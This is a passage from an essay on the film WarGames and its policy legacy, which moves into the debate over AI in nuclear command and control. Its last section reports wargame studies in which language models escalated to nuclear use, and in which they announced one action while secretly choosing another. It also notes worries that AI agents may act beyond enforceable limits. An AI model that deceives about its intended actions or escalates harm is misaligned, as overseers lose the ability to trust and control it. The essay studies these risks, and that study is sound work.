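MEL Magazine's oral history is wrong that privacy concerns prevented the committee from ever being formed. The committee, NTISSC, issued its *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987), which set a minimum level of protection for computers in executive agencies and their contractors. The steering group approved CIA's *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government Telecommunications*. The directive also survived the 1987 act, and a letter from the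 National Security Council (1992) refers to a revised version that the president signed on 5 July 1990.

### Who may launch

Lewis, the writers' hacker adviser, told MEL Magazine that the film's "true legacy" was a safer world. He said the Americans and the Russians took more of their systems offline, and that the measures Reagan took after seeing the film put more humans in the loop.

NSDD-145 contains no such measure. Nothing in the public text concerns missile launches, attack warnings or the president's authority to use nuclear weapons. The censors deleted one passage, just before paragraph 13, but it is probably a version of paragraph 12 in the earlier draft, which otherwise has almost the same layout. That paragraph is about foreign governments buying or leasing property that might help them intercept American communications.

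Lewis doesn't name any other order, and little in the history supports his claim. American missile crews were still turning their own keys in 1983, so there were no relays to replace with people. Strategic Air Command changed its rule on alerting the bombers because of the 1980 false alarms, not the film. Human judgement was under more pressure at the top of the chain of command. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, the option of launching while under attack had become "virtually automatic" in American war plans by 1982. NSDD-145 didn't change that, and the Soviet Union was meanwhile developing Perimeter.

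Better computer security could still have made an accident slightly less likely by keeping out people like David. It would not have helped on 9 November 1979 or in June 1980, when there was no intruder.

### The hacker in Congress and in court

The film also affected Congress, independently of what Reagan said to Vessey. Bankston says lawmakers watched clips of *WarGames* at hearings on hacking bills, and that someone described the film as a realistic picture of the threat.

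Real hackers were also a worry. In the summer of 1983 the FBI was investigating the 414s, a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. One of them, seventeen-year-old Neal Patrick, testified before a House subcommittee that September, when the film was still fresh in people's minds and teenage hackers had become a national security problem.

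In 1984 Congress included the first federal computer crime provisions in a large crime bill. They covered classified information, financial records and government computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 added computer fraud, deliberate damage and trafficking in passwords. It is still the main federal law against computer intrusion, though Lewis calls it "something of a joke". Senator Abraham Ribicoff had proposed a federal computer crime law in 1977, before the film was made. *WarGames* gave lawmakers an example that everyone understood, and may have helped turn a stalled idea into law.

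Kevin Mitnick, who served five years in prison for hacking, had more reason to complain. In the passage that Movie Mom quotes, he says he spent nearly a year in solitary confinement because a prosecutor told a judge that he could launch a nuclear missile by dialling NORAD. Mitnick says he laughed in court, but the judge believed it. This is Mitnick's own account, and if it is accurate, the court got an idea from the film that isn't in it, because David never launches a missile.

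Movie Mom also reports that the Defense Department liked the film's display system so much that it designed one like it. In the film, Beringer nearly starts a war because of what he sees on those screens.

Hackers were fond of the film. Lewis credits it with inspiring DEF CON, an annual convention that attracts thousands of hackers and security professionals. "DEFCON" is the military's term for the alert levels that NORAD moves through in the film. The convention shows *WarGames* every couple of years, and attendees bring their children.

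Parkes was less comfortable with this. He told The Christian Science Monitor's podcast that he had long wondered whether he and Lasker had turned people who were often "very destructive into heroes". He was relieved to learn from Kaplan about the directive, and pleased that *WarGames* and *Sneakers* had also led people into careers in computer security. His worry has some basis, although David breaks in by mistake and isn't especially competent.

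### The 2023 award

The Future of Life Institute gave its 2023 award on the grounds that *WarGames* and *The Day After* had led to "preventative action from leaders". For *WarGames*, it cites Reagan's inquiry into the vulnerability of American defence computers and the directive that followed, NSDD-145. The institute dates the directive to 18 months after he saw the film, but the gap was 15 months. More seriously, NSDD-145 was about protecting information, and there is no sign that it prevented a nuclear war or came close to doing so.

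Reagan had hated nuclear weapons for years before he saw the film, which weakens another possible case for the award, that the film made him more anxious to avoid a war. The National Security Archive notes that before he took office, his advisers wondered whether he would order retaliation on warning of a Soviet attack. In 1982 he received a full briefing on the American war plan, which included an estimate that a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans.

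Reagan's officials learned from other events in 1983 too. In Proud Prophet, a Pentagon war game held in the middle of that year, Vessey and the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, followed standard policy in an escalating crisis, and the first simulated nuclear exchanges killed half a billion people. The political scientist Paul Bracken believes the game made the administration more cautious, though nobody knows whether Weinberger told Reagan about it. The administration also gradually realised that Soviet leaders feared an American first strike. Reagan began to seek better relations but made real progress only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985.

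*The Day After* has a stronger claim than *WarGames* to have influenced Reagan. He wrote in his diary on 10 October 1983 that the film had "left me greatly depressed", and the Future of Life Institute says he credited it in his memoirs with changing his mind about nuclear policy. The institute also says the film led him to sign the 1987 treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, but this gives too little credit to Gorbachev, who also had to sign it. For *WarGames*, the best witness is Weinberg, who says it reinforced what Reagan already believed.

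## How the film is used in today's debate on AI in nuclear command

Officials who want more AI in nuclear command mention *WarGames* to reassure people, while critics mention it to alarm them. Both are usually thinking of the last act, in which the machine tries to launch the missiles itself.

### Cotton's reassurance

On 19 November 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which operates American nuclear forces, spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A month earlier he had said in a speech that AI would improve the command's decisions, and some people took him to mean that AI should make them. According to the CSIS transcript, *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024), he called the film's computer, WOPR, "that AI machine that everyone is scared about" and said his headquarters did not have one and never would.

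Cotton wanted decision support, meaning software that gathers, sorts or recommends and leaves the decision to a person. He said that terabytes of data were going to waste, and that AI could help his staff use surveillance reports and keep track of their own forces. If the president asked for a plan, Cotton also wanted to come back with options in a couple of minutes rather than a couple of hours.

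This is a fair answer to anyone who fears McKittrick's relays, because nothing Cotton described would fire a missile. It is less reassuring about the danger in the first two-thirds of the film, which is that a general believes what his computers show him. Software that sorts surveillance reports and helps prepare options faster would be used at that stage. The hours saved could be used to check the options, but a president might also just decide sooner.

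Critics use the same film as a warning. In June 2026 The New Republic ran Daniel Boguslaw's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* under a picture from *WarGames*, with a caption saying that "we're hurtling toward that uncertain future". A CSIS essay on an earlier proposal instead describes WOPR as the machine that averts disaster, in contrast to Skynet, which starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. The plot of *WarGames* supports both this description and the critics' use of the film as a warning.

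### An American dead hand

That earlier proposal came from two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), who argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States might need an automated system to order nuclear retaliation. They made this case even though they expected readers to think of WOPR, Skynet and Dr. Strangelove's doomsday machine.

They argued that retaliation takes time, because someone has to detect the attack, choose a response and send the order. Soviet bombers would have needed hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes and submarine missiles to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might take six. If the warning became too short for a president to act, an enemy might believe it could strike without facing retaliation.

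They considered three other remedies but saw serious drawbacks in each. The United States could build forces able to survive a surprise attack, adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack coming, or put its own missiles close enough to frighten its rivals into arms control. Under their fourth option, the president would approve a set of responses in advance, and AI would detect an attack, choose a response from the set and direct it. This goes further than McKittrick's proposal, which left the president to give the order when an attack came.

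Lowther and McGiffin admitted that AI often fails, and that a program can master the board game Go by playing itself repeatedly, while nuclear war offers no such practice. In the film, Joshua learns not to launch through exactly that kind of practice. They said that shrinking decision time concerned them more than any particular remedy, but they returned to the idea of a dead hand in March 2024, in the War on the Rocks article "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever".

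In *Whither Skynet?* (2019), the weapons analyst Luke O'Brien denied that warning time had shrunk. He pointed out that Russia's new hypersonic glider, Avangard, is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but they were during the Cold War too. And some American missile submarines are always at sea, where a surprise attack on the capital would not reach them.

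O'Brien also doubted that the software would have reliable information, because an enemy would feed it false data before a war and destroy sensors and communications once the war began. A Go program, by contrast, always has the correct position of every stone. He preferred cheaper precautions such as mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, and sealed orders for submarine captains to follow if the government is gone.

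AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) agrees that gliders are not much faster than older missiles, but argues that they steer around sensors and so leave leaders less than ten minutes to respond. O'Brien has the stronger argument for gliders like Avangard, because they are launched on a large missile that warning satellites can detect. The president would know that something was coming, though not where it would land. Even with only six minutes' warning, he wouldn't have to retaliate within that time, because submarines would survive the attack and could retaliate later.

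### The rules in December 2026

The United States, Britain and France promised in a 2022 United Nations working paper to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the paper doesn't mention AI. Its wording is still the broadest of these promises, because "informing" a decision should include warning of an attack and preparing options. The State Department put similar language in a draft declaration on military AI, then dropped it from the published version.

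Section 1638 of the US defence authorization act for fiscal 2025 calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers lists it among measures that prohibit fully autonomous decisions, but calling for a human in the loop is weaker than prohibiting autonomous decisions.

On 16 November 2024, three days before Cotton's talk, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House wording quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024). The statement isn't binding. It covers only the decision, so it would allow AI to produce the warning, the assessment and the list of options.

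Donald Trump and Xi discussed some of the same issues at their Washington summit in September 2026. Xi called for AI to remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but requiring humans to be "involved" is weaker than requiring human "control". Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government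 had explained how the agreement would work.

According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have now said in some form that humans will control nuclear use. Russia is among the seven, although a former commander of its missile forces has said that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it. Russia could argue that Perimeter is consistent with its commitment, since people still send the system's launch orders.

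Shortly before the Washington summit, Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that "human in the loop" has no agreed definition and that there is no way to hold anyone to it. He wanted a formal commitment from the nuclear powers, regular reports on the AI they use in nuclear operations, and independent audits. He has a point about definitions, because most promises to keep a human in the loop would have been met by the duty officer of June 1980, who had no real choice about alerting the bombers.

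### Which of the film's failures still apply

Joshua Keating, a Vox journalist, spent several months reporting on AI and nuclear weapons. Staff at the Los Alamos laboratory assured him that they were not building Skynet. In *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), he said he had become less worried about AI taking control of the weapons and more worried about people using them with AI's help. He asked how much comfort there is in a human having a finger on the button if people get all their information from AI. On this view, the film's ending is a poor guide to the danger, but several of the failures earlier in the film are still possible.

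No American official proposes replacing the launch crews with AI. AI Frontiers argues that no government will hand over launch decisions, because leaders would not give up the most important decision of their lives and voters would punish any who tried. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The argument is convincing about replacing presidents but less so about replacing their subordinates. A ruler who doesn't trust his officers might want a force that always obeys, like McKittrick's.

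Intruders are still a danger, but an enemy may no longer need a back door like the one in *WarGames*. If a system relies on sensors and intelligence reports, an enemy can feed it false data through those normal channels. Keeping outsiders out, as NSDD-145 tried to do, does little to prevent this.

**The exercise that looked real.** Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing images with AI, worries that AI errors could similarly be mistaken for fact in nuclear planning. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many ordinary military networks feed into them or could. An image-recognition program might mislabel a vehicle, a language model might repeat the mistake in an intelligence summary, and planners might then build options on that summary without knowing AI was involved. Shanahan calls these cascading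 effects and wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

This could also weaken the check that worked in 1979, which was to compare the warning with independent sensors. If one model processes the data from all the sensors, it may introduce the same error into each set of readings, and the readings will seem to the officers to match.

It is unclear how far AI has been integrated into nuclear command. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. But he also quoted Cotton telling a Senate subcommittee that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) stated that integration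 was under way and that the safeguards were not ready.

There are good reasons to want some AI in nuclear command. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, says that AI could improve how early-warning systems process and verify information. O'Brien gives an example from 1962, when American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship loading at a nuclear storage base and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts didn't connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis was over. Meanwhile, American commanders were planning to invade Cuba without knowing that it probably had nuclear warheads.

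The failure that applies most directly is believing the screen. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement, and Shanahan expects it to be worst when people are frightened and short of time. Keating points out that better software could increase it. If a new warning system halved the number of false alarms but made commanders three times as likely to believe each one, they would believe 50% more false alarms.

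Keating and AI Frontiers both regard a machine taking the launch codes as the less likely danger. Shanahan doesn't dismiss it entirely, because he expects armed forces to adopt AI agents, programs that carry out tasks across several systems with little supervision. He thinks enforcing limits on what these agents do will be much harder than directing them to a task.

In WarGames, the missile silos are set to fire if headquarters goes silent. The nearest real system is still Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built. The 2022 American promise to keep a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons would rule out a fully automatic American version.

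The film has only one machine, so it leaves out the danger that two armies' software, interpreting and answering each other's moves, could escalate a conventional fight before their commanders understood what was happening. Keating compares this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index lost 9% within minutes. He takes the comparison from Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official.

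### Language models in crisis games

Unlike Joshua, some of today's language models treat a game differently from a real war. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models played when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

In the best-known early experiment, from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

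In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another and against copies of themselves in 21 games between two nuclear powers. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an action and then secretly chose one, which could be different. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen.

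The models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents escalated lesser attacks by GPT-5.2 into all-out war twice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but with a deadline it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them.

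The New York Post said in a headline that the models were more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, and AI Frontiers called the headline accurate. Payne's tournament cannot show this because it had no human players. The 95% figure is also a share of games rather than decisions. The two-player games had 329 turns in total, so an average game had about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 95% of games would include at least one.

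The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Joshua has a similar problem, since its goal is to win and its programming doesn't account for the harm a war does. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that the scenarios are artificial.

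Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, asked simpler questions many more times. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, varied the country and the wording, and gave every version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended threatening to use them 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

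The answers also varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and not in others. Models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, although Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

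The instability in these tests is relevant to any software that recommends options, because an officer who asked the same question twice could get a nuclear threat the first time and diplomacy the second. But a game differs from a command system, and a military product with its own instructions and documents might behave differently from the models tested. Developers have also released newer models since then. Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and Cotton was talking about sorting data.

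Neither experiment was designed to test whether a model would doubt a warning and check it, as Beringer does. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice answers did not include asking for more information.
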